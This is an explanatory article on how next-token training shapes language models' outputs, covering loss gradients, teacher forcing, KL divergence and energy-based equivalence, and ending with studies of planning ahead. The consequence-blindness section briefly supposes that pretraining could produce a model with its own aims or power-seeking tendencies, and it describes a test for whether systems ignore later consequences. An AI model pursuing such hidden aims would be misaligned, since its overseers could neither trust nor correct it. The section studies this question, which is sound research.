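# How next-token training shapes which continuations language models generate

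## What is a language model trained to do, and how does it then write?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the idea with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which "all" should get a high probability and "wasn't" a very low one. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by having the network predict enormous amounts of existing text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words.

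A program that can predict text can also write it by picking one of the probable next words, adding it to the end of the text, and repeating the process with a new prediction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested producing text this way in 1948. Some language models use other designs, such as diffusion models, which work on a whole block of text at once. But even *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes left-to-right prediction as the mainstream scheme in state-of-the-art models.

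### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a rarer word takes several. The usual way to build the vocabulary, the fixed list of all tokens, is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) applies it to the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so it becomes a new symbol d, and the string shrinks to "dcddc". Now "dc" is the most common pair and becomes e, which leaves "ede". The string has gone from eight symbols to three, but the list of symbols is longer. On real text, the same procedure turns about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. English words tend to need fewer tokens than German ones because so much of the text is English.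 In the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, Jurafsky and Martin count three tokens each for "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content).

The prefix is all the text before the token to be predicted, including any prompt a user has typed. The network takes the prefix as input and computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

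Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The probabilities add up to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. Because e to any power is positive, no token gets a probability of zero, however odd it would be in that position.

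So far this covers one token. To get from there to whole texts takes only the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, "all" has probability .44, and once "all" is added to the prefix, "the" has probability .77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. The same network, with the same weights, computes every factor in the product, however long the prefix is. The practical reason, according to Baptista and colleagues, is that a separate set of weights for each position would need far more data to fit and far more storage.

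The chain rule is an identity that holds for every probability distribution over texts, and it doesn't assume that people compose their sentences from left to right. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that it follows that, for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. So writing one token at a time doesn't, in principle, rule out any kind of text. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether training finds that predictor.

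### The next-token loss

Training measures how badly the model predicted each token with the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy loss. At a single position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.605.

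Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The cat sat down." and each word and the full stop is one token. With made-up probabilities, the scoring could go like this:

| Prefix | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| The cat | sat | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| The cat sat | down | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| The cat sat down | . | 0.50 | 0.693 |

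The losses add up to 9.21, or 2.30 per token on average. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 at every position. "Cat" has a high loss because so many nouns can follow "The", and a better model could not reduce it much. Real text is only partly predictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss.

The product of the four probabilities is 0.0001, which is the probability the chain rule gives for "cat sat down." after "The". Minus the logarithm of 0.0001 is 9.21, the same as the sum of the four losses, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The next-token losses over any text add up to exactly minus the log-probability of the whole text, so a lower total loss means a higher probability for that text. Baptista and colleagues derive the loss by starting from the aim of making the model's distribution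 over whole sequences match that of real text, then using the chain rule to split this aim into one term per position.

An optimiser shifts all the weights slightly against the gradient of the average loss on a batch of text, then repeats this with the next batch. Nobody has to label the text because, as Raschka explains, it supplies both the inputs and the answers. A chunk of five tokens yields four predictions to score, since each token after the first is the answer for the tokens before it. But the loss has no term for truth or usefulness, so a false sentence in the training text counts in the same way as a true one.

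### Training on real text, writing from its own

The phrase "next-token prediction" covers two different procedures, and Bachmann and Nagarajan complain, with reason, that arguments about language models often run them together.

In training, every prediction starts from the real preceding text. In the example above, the model gave "cat" a probability of only 0.01 and may have given "dog" 0.03, but the next row of the table still has the prefix "The cat" because those are the words in the text. This method is called teacher forcing, and Bachmann and Nagarajan trace it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game of Shannon's in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece. After a wrong guess, the player learns the right answer and writes it down, so the next guess always starts from correct text, no matter how many earlier guesses were wrong.

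Teacher forcing also makes training fast. Because the whole text is already known, the network can compute its predictions for all positions in a single pass, with a mask that blocks each position from using any later token. Baptista and colleagues note that the model never has to generate a sequence during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026), which proposes a modification to teacher forcing, still calls the method the implicit standard for transformers, the network design of nearly all current language models.

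When the model writes, each token it selects becomes part of the prefix for all later ones, because there is no correct text to use instead. This process is called autoregressive generation. Given the prompt "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", the program turns it into tokens, runs the network, and gets a distribution in which "Charles" should rank high. It selects a token, say "Charles", appends it, and runs the network again on the longer prefix, where "Darwin" should now be very probable. The basic loop repeats these steps, without changing earlier tokens, until it selects a special token that marks the end of the response.

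*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction in its definitions, with one loss for predictions made on real prefixes and another for the final answer the model reaches on prefixes it generated itself. The complaint that small errors accumulate over a long text is about generation. The complaint that a model never learns some skills, because it always has the correct text during training, is about teacher forcing. Answering one of these complaints does not answer the other.

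### Choosing the token

The network outputs probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to choose one. The rule is not part of the network, and users can often adjust it.

The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the token with the highest probability. After "So long and thanks for" it takes "all", and the same prompt always leads to the same text. The other simple rule, sampling, draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100 and "that" in about 8. By the chain rule, drawing each token in turn from its next-token distribution produces every complete text with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Greedy choice has no comparable guarantee, and it can miss the most probable text because the most probable token at one step can lead to a less probable text overall.

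The temperature is a constant that divides all the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the four-word example rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it is .95. As the temperature goes to zero, sampling turns into greedy choice. Practitioners also use refinements such as beam search, which carries several partial texts forward together, and truncated sampling, which drops the least probable tokens before the draw.

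### Base models and the systems people use

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given, including a request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a GPT model received "Translate to French: The small dog" and continued with "The small dog crossed the road", which is a reasonable continuation but not a translation.

Post-training trains the base model further. It starts with the same next-token loss, applied to examples of requests and good responses. It then uses human or automatic judgements of which responses are better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Deployed assistants have gone through all of these stages, so their behaviour shows the combined effects of pretraining and post-training.

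### More continuations than anyone could list

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible continuations of one token, 2.5 billion of two tokens, and about 10^94 of twenty tokens, which is about one medium-length sentence. A training set of 15 trillion tokens has at most 15 trillion places where a twenty-token passage can begin, so even if no passage repeated, it would contain fewer than one in 10^80 of the possibilities. Nearly all of the rest are gibberish, but if only ten tokens were sensible at each step, there would still be 10^20 sensible continuations, several million times as many as the training set could contain.

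Generation cannot go through every possible continuation either. Baptista and colleagues consider computing the probability of each one and picking the highest, but they dismiss this as intractable because the computation grows exponentially with length. Generating twenty tokens one at a time requires only 50,000 probabilities at each step, or a million in all. The model can compute the probability of any one of the 10^94 possible continuations by multiplying twenty conditional probabilities, but it never lists or compares them all.

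Long before large networks, Bengio and colleagues (2003) observed in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a word sequence used to test a model will probably differ from every sequence in its training text, so a record of which sequences have occurred is not enough. Pretraining does not address this problem directly. At each position in existing text, it checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Yet the resulting model can write pages of coherent text that appear nowhere in its training data.

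## Which continuations does the training loss score?

The next-token loss depends only on the probability of the observed token. But that probability depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so an update also changes the logits of tokens that did not appear in the text. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit shows how large this effect is.

### One update, worked through

Write z_v for the logit of token v, p_v for its probability, and y for the token that actually came next. Since p_y is e^(z_y) divided by the sum of e^(z_u) over all tokens u, the loss is

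−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_u e^(z_u)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_v is e^(z_v) divided by the same sum, which equals p_v. The first term adds −1 if v is the observed token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss is therefore p_v − 1 for the observed token and p_v − 0 for every other token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this derivative as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what happened.

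Suppose the prefix is "She opened the", the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the training text continues with "letter". Each logit moves against its derivative, here with a step of size 1:

| Token | Probability before | Derivative | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| letter (observed) | 0.30 | −0.70 | +0.70 | 0.56 |
| window | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
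| cloud | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

Each probability in the last column is the old probability multiplied by e to the power of the change in its logit, then divided by the total so that the four add up to one. The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.58.

Training pushes "door" down the most, even though "She opened the door" is a good way to begin a sentence and "She opened the cloud" is not. In the formula, the push on an alternative depends only on its current probability, not on the text that would have followed it.

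Over a large corpus, this partly evens out. If "She opened the" occurs a hundred times, the average derivative for a token is its probability minus the fraction of times it came next. Texts that continue with "door" raise its probability, the others lower it, and these effects cancel once the model's probability equals the frequency. But a prefix of several hundred tokens will usually occur only once, so no other text with the same prefix restores the probability that the alternatives lost.

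Supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example responses, has the same loss. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the correction to the observed token's logit is 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gave that token, so the correction is largest for the tokens the model considered least likely. Such a token may carry new information, be a mistake, or be one of several interchangeable wordings, and the correction is equally large in each case.

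A training step lowers the logit of every token except the observed one, but it can raise some of those tokens' probabilities. Each probability depends on every logit. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives that raising a token's own logit changes its probability at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and raising another token's logit changes it at the rate −p_i p_j. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the second is the observed one. After a gradient step of size 1 on the logits, the probabilities are about 0.909, 0.067 and 0.024. The third token's probability more than doubles because its own logit hardly moves while the dominant token's logit falls by 0.98. Raising the observed token's probability therefore lowers its competitors' total probability but not necessarily each one's, although Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Diversity or Precision?* that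 it forces the competitors' probabilities down.

A training update changes the logits by changing the network's weights. The last layer computes each logit by multiplying a hidden vector, the network's internal summary of the prefix, by the token's vector. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) takes the derivative of the loss with respect to this hidden vector. The gradient pushes the hidden vector towards the observed token's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors.

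### What would have followed "door"

Suppose the training sentence is "She opened the letter and read it twice." Under teacher forcing, the model's next prediction starts from "She opened the letter", whatever it predicted after "She opened the". On this sentence, training never computes what the model would write after "She opened the door", so the loss doesn't measure whether that text would have been good. If "She opened the door" occurs elsewhere in the corpus, training scores only the words that follow it there and their immediate alternatives.

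A lookup-table model stores a separate list of logits for every possible prefix, so prefixes share no parameters. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) writes the training objective as a sum over prefixes, each weighted in proportion to how often it occurs in the corpus. A prefix that never occurs has zero weight, so the gradient on its logits in the lookup table is zero and training never changes its next-token probabilities.

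Whole texts that pass through such a prefix do change in probability. The update cut the first factor in the chain-rule product for "door and stepped outside" from 0.50 to 0.28 and, in a lookup table, left the other factors unchanged. Every text that starts with "door" therefore lost 44% of its probability, whether it continued as a short story or as gibberish, so the probabilities of these texts relative to each other stayed the same.

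There are far fewer branches than texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, any other twenty-token continuation first differs from a given twenty-token passage at one of twenty positions, where it has one of 49,999 alternative tokens. The roughly 10^94 unobserved continuations therefore fall into just under a million branches. A continuation that matches the passage for fifteen tokens benefits from fifteen raised probabilities before it reaches the token whose probability training lowered. A faithful paraphrase that begins with a different word gets none of those benefits. In a lookup table, then, an unobserved text benefits only if it starts with the same tokens as an observed one, however similar their meanings are.

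Large language models use the same weights for all prefixes, so an update on one sentence also changes their predictions after prefixes that never appeared in training. The loss on that sentence does not measure these changes.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Over a whole corpus, the loss compares the distribution of the data with that of the model. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over texts x drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. It is called the forward KL divergence when P is the data distribution and Q is the model's, and the reverse KL divergence when they are swapped. Aboulalaâ shows that minimising the forward KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the next-token loss, because the two differ only by the entropy of the data,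 which does not depend on the model's weights.

The two directions can rank the same models differently. Suppose that in the data a certain prefix continues with "door" in 49.95% of cases, with "letter" in another 49.95%, and with "cloud" in 0.1%. Here are two imperfect models:

| Model | door | letter | cloud | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
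| Narrow | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out model, even though one in five of its samples is "cloud". The narrow model gives almost no probability to "letter", which accounts for half the data, and the logarithm turns that into a very large penalty. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model because nearly everything it generates is common in the data, and the missing "letter" adds little to the divergence because the model so rarely produces it.

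Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, saw this narrowing in distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher. They trained a student with reverse KL on its own rollouts, and 6.8% of the tokens it generated were at positions where its probability was widely spread, compared with 18.5% for the teacher. Adding forward KL at the positions where the teacher was uncertain preserved more of the spread, so the direction of the divergence is at least part of the cause, though the student's smaller size might also contribute. Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, uses forward KL, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) contrasts it with the reverse KL of distillation on the student's own text.

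Any text in the data must get some probability, because the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Forward KL also penalizes probability given to texts outside the data, but only indirectly, because the model's probabilities must add up to one. If the model gives those texts a total probability of ε, only 1 − ε remains for the texts in the data, and the forward KL cannot be lower than −log(1 − ε). That minimum is 0.01 when ε is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 2.30 when it is 90%. Aboulalaâ writes that forward KL places "zero penalty" on texts outside the data, which is correct term by term, since a text with P(x) = 0 contributes nothing to the average. The indirect penalty also appears in the derivative of the loss with respect to an unobserved token's logit, which is p_v and is never zero under softmax.

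The training loss penalizes unsupported text only through the probability that such text takes away from observed text, and this penalty is often small. Suppose 3% of the probability at each position goes to tokens that could not sensibly follow. Redistributing that 3% among the remaining tokens, in proportion to their current probabilities, would lower the loss by only 0.03 per token. The penalty also doesn't depend on quality. An excellent new sentence and a line of nonsense are penalized equally if both are absent from the data and the model gives them the same probability.

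Aboulalaâ also attributes language models' ability to produce new text to the forward direction of the KL divergence, because a model that has to cover the whole corpus will fill in the gaps around it. The forward direction is not enough without his other premise, that a transformer cannot raise the probability of one text without raising that of neighbouring texts. A lookup table can, so it can get arbitrarily close to the minimum of the forward KL by copying the frequencies in the corpus, which drives the probability of every unseen text towards zero.

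### The same gradient as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its probability distribution over actions. The usual training method, the policy gradient, averages r(a) × ∇log p_a over actions a drawn from the policy, where r(a) is the reward for action a, p_a is the action's probability under the policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights.

The next-token loss fits this form exactly if each action is the choice of one token. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu et al.) shows that the reward must then be 1/p_y for the observed token and zero for every other token, with 1/p_y treated as a constant when taking the gradient. The model draws the observed token with probability p_y, so the average update is p_y × (1/p_y) × ∇log p_y, which equals ∇log p_y. This is minus the gradient of the loss, which is the direction training follows. In the example, the model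 would draw "letter" 30% of the time and receive a reward of 3.33 each time.

A reward of zero for "door" is consistent with the fall in its logit because, as Li and colleagues note, subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. If the constant is 1, the reward is 2.33 for "letter" and −1 for each alternative. The loss can therefore be described as either punishing the alternatives or ignoring them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the identity in a third way, with tokens drawn from a fixed dataset and an advantage (the reward relative to the average) of 1 for each token.

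Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, apply the identity to whole responses and attribute excessively large gradients and poor generalisation to the factor 1/p. The claim about large gradients is misleading because, as Li and colleagues observe, the reward of 1/p is earned only with probability p, so the two factors cancel. For an observed token with probability 0.001, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.999, not about −1,000.

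The weighting may still do harm. *On the Generalization of SFT* multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which nearly removes the correction for very unlikely tokens. Its experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked solutions. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss, and 31.6% with the modified loss. In that setting, strong corrections towards unlikely tokens seem to have greatly limited the improvement, even though the gradients on the logits were not exploding.

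Next-token training still differs from reinforcement learning as practitioners use the term. The identity concerns only one token after a real prefix. Li and colleagues note that averaging over tokens from the model does not mean the model generated the prefixes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a whole rollout, and the reward can depend on all of it. The policy gradient then weights each token by the rewards that come after it, usually minus a baseline for the model's expected reward.

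Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model writes "She opened the door and stepped outside" and a scoring rule rates the sentence above the baseline. Training then makes "door" more likely because the whole sentence scored well. Next-token training on the sentence about the letter makes "door" less likely without generating any of the words that would follow it. Reinforcement learning also leaves gaps, since it scores only the rollouts that the model samples.

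The two procedures differ greatly in practice when the identity is applied to a whole response. If each of twenty observed tokens has a probability of 0.30, the model would reproduce the passage about once in 29 billion attempts. The reward for doing so would be 29 billion, which makes the average correct in theory, but a practical sampling run would never produce the passage. Teacher forcing computes the same gradient without sampling.

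### Can a prediction change what comes next?

During pretraining, the model's predictions do not affect which token comes next in the text, because the training data already exist. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post that GPT-4 largely wrote from one person's ideas, calls such training "consequence-blind". The best prediction depends only on how likely each token is to appear in the data, not on what would happen if the model produced it. Training therefore gives the model no reason to favour a token because it would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

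The following example adds numbers to a toy case from a comment under the post. Suppose the first token is 0 in half the texts and 1 in the other half. After 0 the second token is always 0, and after 1 it is any of eight tokens with equal probability. If a model gave the first 0 a probability of 0.9, the second token would be easier to predict in text it generated, but its average training loss on the first token would rise from 0.69 to 1.20. Under teacher forcing, the lowest possible average loss on the second token would stay at 1.04, because half the training texts still start with 1. If training instead measured the loss on text the model had written itself, always starting with 0 would bring the loss on both tokens down to zero.

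A model trained without regard to the consequences of its outputs can still learn to look ahead. In the post's example of a chess game, predicting the next move may require working out the replies to it. The post also notes that in a transformer, the gradient of a later loss flows back into the computations at earlier positions, because later positions use their results. Training can therefore shape a model to prepare for later predictions. But this gradient never passes through the choice of an earlier token, since the model doesn't choose tokens during training.

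The argument is about what training rewards and doesn't settle how the finished model behaves. The same post concedes that a model trained to predict people who plan and seek power will predict planning and power-seeking as part of the text it imitates. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, also from 2023, agrees that pretraining should produce a consequence-blind model but names further ways it might not, such as by producing a model with its own aims.

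The test in the title is a game in which a system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future selves, so that cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step. A system that ignores consequences should not cooperate. Some forms of Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, failed the test even when the learner put no weight on future rewards, and so did some supervised learning with a second learning process wrapped around it. These results show that training a system on a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee that it will ignore later consequences. The post proposes ways of running the test on pretrained language models but doesn't report results for them.

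*How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes an explicit exception for training on text that language models wrote or influenced, and predicts that such text will form a growing share of the data. The data then depend on what models do, and the post says it is unclear how this affects the aim of training, in theory or in practice. The derivation above still holds within any single update, because the text is fixed by then and the derivative is still p_v − 1 or p_v − 0, whoever wrote it. The dependence arises over a longer loop, in which a model writes text, people keep and publish some of it, and a later model trains on what they kept. The gradient includes no term for this loop, but the selection can still favour some outputs because of their effects on readers. Reinforcement learning in post-training goes further by scoring the model's own rollouts, so the argument for consequence-blindness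 does not extend to assistants trained that way.

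## How can a model weigh future text without searching through it?

Suppose only seven complete texts can follow a prefix. One starts with token A and has a probability of 0.4. The other six start with token B, and each has a probability of 0.1.

| First token | Completions | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The correct probability of a first token is the total probability of all the texts that start with it, so A should get 0.4 and B should get 0.6. The same rule applies at every later position. The model outputs a single number for B, but the correct number is the sum of the probabilities of all six texts that start with B. Greedy decoding would choose B here, although the most probable complete text starts with A.

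Training can estimate these sums without listing the completions, because each training text is one completion drawn from the distribution. In 1,000 texts with this prefix, A comes next in about 400 and B in about 600. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these frequencies, so B's probability approaches 0.6 without the model comparing the six texts. The people who wrote the texts had already looked ahead. For example, someone who intends to write "elephant" writes "an" first, which adds one to the count for "an".

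The number of completions doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimate. With 1,000 texts, the typical sampling error for B is about 0.015, and it would be the same if B had six million completions whose probabilities added up to 0.6. But most long prefixes occur only once, so a model has to estimate their sums from similar prefixes.

### Scoring whole texts

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what this implies for a model's logits. They compare language models with energy-based models, which give each complete response a single score. If x is the prompt, y is a response and R(x, y) is its score, an energy-based model sets

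P(y | x) = e^R(x, y) / Σ e^R(x, y′)

where the sum runs over every possible response y′. The score depends on the whole text, so a bad ending can lower the probability of a response with a promising start. The drawback is the denominator, which has far too many terms to add up.

An autoregressive model has a much smaller denominator at each position, with one term per token in the vocabulary. Write q(s, v) for the logit of token v after prefix s, and V(s) for the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σ e^q(s, v). The log-probability of v is then q(s, v) − V(s). For a response of three tokens, with q₁, q₂ and q₃ as the logits of those tokens and V₁, V₂ and V₃ as the values of V just before each one, the chain rule gives

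log P = (q₁ − V₁) + (q₂ − V₂) + (q₃ − V₃)

The same terms in a different grouping are

log P = (q₁ − V₂) + (q₂ − V₃) + q₃ − V₁

The last term, V₁, depends only on the prompt. The rest is a sum of scores, one per token: r₁ = q₁ − V₂, r₂ = q₂ − V₃ and r₃ = q₃. This sum is the score R of an energy-based model, and V₁ is the logarithm of that model's denominator. Every autoregressive model is therefore also an energy-based model.

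The mapping works in the other direction too. Given the per-token scores r, the logits are

q(s, v) = r(s, v) + V(s followed by v)

The token that ends the text has nothing after it, so its logit is just its score. From there, one can compute the logits of earlier tokens one position at a time, working backwards to the start. The soft value of a prefix s, written V(s), is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of all completions of s.

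In the A/B tree, suppose the one text that starts with A scores log 4 (about 1.39) and the six that start with B each score 0. Suppose also that each text's score comes entirely from its last token, so r is 0 for A and B themselves. The soft value is then log 4 after A and log 6 (about 1.79) after B. These are the logits of the two tokens, and softmax turns them into the correct probabilities, 4/10 and 6/10. Each completion after B scores lower than the one after A, but the soft value is higher after B because it adds up six completions.

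This recursion is known in reinforcement learning as the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best option available afterwards. The soft version replaces the value of the best option with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the values of all the options, and it describes the best policy for an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Here the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Blondel and colleagues point out that the equation has an explicit solution in this case because a text only gets longer. In many other problems, an agent can return to an earlier state, so the equation has to be solved by repeated approximation.

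For a model that fits its training text perfectly, the "reward" for a response is its log-probability in the data plus a constant, so nobody designs it. A high soft value means that a lot of probable text can follow.

### The same minimum at a very different cost

Blondel and colleagues assume that the scores of an energy-based model and the logits of an autoregressive model can be adjusted freely, with a separate number for every input. They prove that both models then have the same lowest average loss on any data, and that the mapping turns the best per-token scores into the best logits. Teacher forcing, which uses one real token at a time, therefore has the same optimum as a method that normalises over all possible responses at once.

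This partly follows from the chain rule, which guarantees that some next-token predictor matches the data exactly. The new part is the formula for the logits. If a predictor reaches the minimum loss, its logits must include the soft value of everything that could follow.

Converting energy-based scores to an autoregressive model's logits takes far more computation than the reverse. V now stands for the size of the vocabulary and T for the length of the response. Computing a response's score from the logits takes on the order of V × T operations, because each of the T positions needs one softmax denominator. Computing the logits from the scores takes on the order of V^T operations, because the soft value at the start adds up every completion. For the twenty-token continuations counted earlier, that is about 10^94 operations, compared with a million in the other direction. Training never converts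 scores to logits. It adjusts the logits directly until they fit the texts, and the optimal logits contain the soft values whether or not anyone has calculated them.

To check the theory, Blondel and colleagues trained models in settings small enough to sum over every possible sequence. One setting had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, for 4,096 possible sequences, and another had 4 tokens and length 8, for 65,536. Both kinds of model were transformers, but the autoregressive model could use only earlier tokens, while the energy-based model read the entire sequence and output one score. The researchers tried networks with 3,633 and 76,609 weights.

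The two models' losses stayed close throughout training and converged to the same minimum. After the mapping, the energy-based model's logits also matched the autoregressive model's, except when the target distribution put nearly all its probability on one sequence. In that case, the distributions still converged but the logits did not, because very different logits can all give a token a probability close to 1.

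These experiments confirm the algebra and show that gradient descent can reach the shared minimum in a tiny case. They don't test generalisation, because the loss included every possible sequence with its exact probability.

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the theorem and a working model. The proof assumes that q and r can be any functions, and it ignores both optimisation error (training stops short of the best weights) and approximation error (no setting of the weights is exactly right). An energy-based model can read the whole text before scoring it, whereas an autoregressive model must use the prefix alone to produce a logit that accounts for the future. They describe this as a double burden on q, which must supply both the local score and the soft value, and leave open how much harder q is to learn than R.

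If no logit is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the model and the exact energy-based distribution is at most 2Tε, where T is the number of tokens. For twenty tokens and an error of 0.01, that bound is 0.4. A large enough transformer can make ε arbitrarily small, although the existence proof needs internal vectors that grow with the vocabulary. But ε is the largest error over all prefixes, including those that never occur in the data, and the training loss doesn't directly limit the errors on those.

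Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing itself for some failures of lookahead. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective has the right minimum, so the problem must be in reaching it. Their argument defends the objective but doesn't help when a training run gets stuck before reaching that minimum.

The lay summary published with the conference version of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* goes further, concluding that a model with perfect next-word predictions is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The "as if" is needed because a table of frequencies for the A/B tree would have exactly the right soft values without planning anything. At the first step, it would contain only the numbers 0.4 and 0.6. The theorem determines what the probabilities must equal, but finding out how a trained network arrives at them requires experiments.

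### Do networks prepare for later tokens?

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations for why a transformer's hidden vectors at one position contain information that helps with predictions at later positions. The first is "pre-caching", in which the network computes something that is useless for predicting the next token but helps with later ones. The second is "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to be useful later.

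The paper tells them apart using "myopic" training, which blocks the gradient from later losses to earlier positions. That gradient is what could teach a network to prepare. If a myopic network does just as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary one gains little from pre-caching.

They first built a task in which it helps to compute values in advance for later positions. Each position receives a random number x, and the right answer is usually x itself. With probability p, however, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions, so a position's own sine never affects its own answer. A two-layer network can easily solve the task if every position still computes its sine in the first layer for later positions to add up.

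Ordinary training produced this solution. With p at 0.3, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p at 0.01, when about 90% of the sines would never be needed, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10, respectively. Each position's sine could be read with a linear probe, a simple model fitted to extract a quantity from the hidden vectors, at the place where the strategy would put it.

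Ordinary text gave a much weaker result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 124 million weights on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to tokens before the current one | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit at this size. In another test, a network trained only to predict the next token, using an ordinary network's hidden vectors for earlier positions, reached a loss of 3.26. The ordinary network therefore gave up very little accuracy on the present token to help predict later ones.

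The gap widened with size in the Pythia models, an open family tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining before the comparison, so some of the gap may come from incomplete adjustment to the new training rule. The 64-token passages also left little room for preparation over long distances. The results show that next-token training can teach a network to prepare when a task requires it, and they suggest that small models of ordinary text mostly don't need to.

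*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the task matters. It measured how much information a network's computations on the prefix carried about tokens several steps ahead. On text from an artificial grammar, this information faded steadily with distance. On a path-finding task, where the early steps depend on the destination, the amount of information stayed comparatively high. This was true both of models trained only on the next token and of those trained to predict several tokens at once. But a network may carry information about a future token without using it to choose the present one, and only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

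### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known intervention. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how a network chooses a rhyme, using a replacement model that imitates the network with 30 million features. Each feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. This contradicted the initial hypothesis that the network would improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

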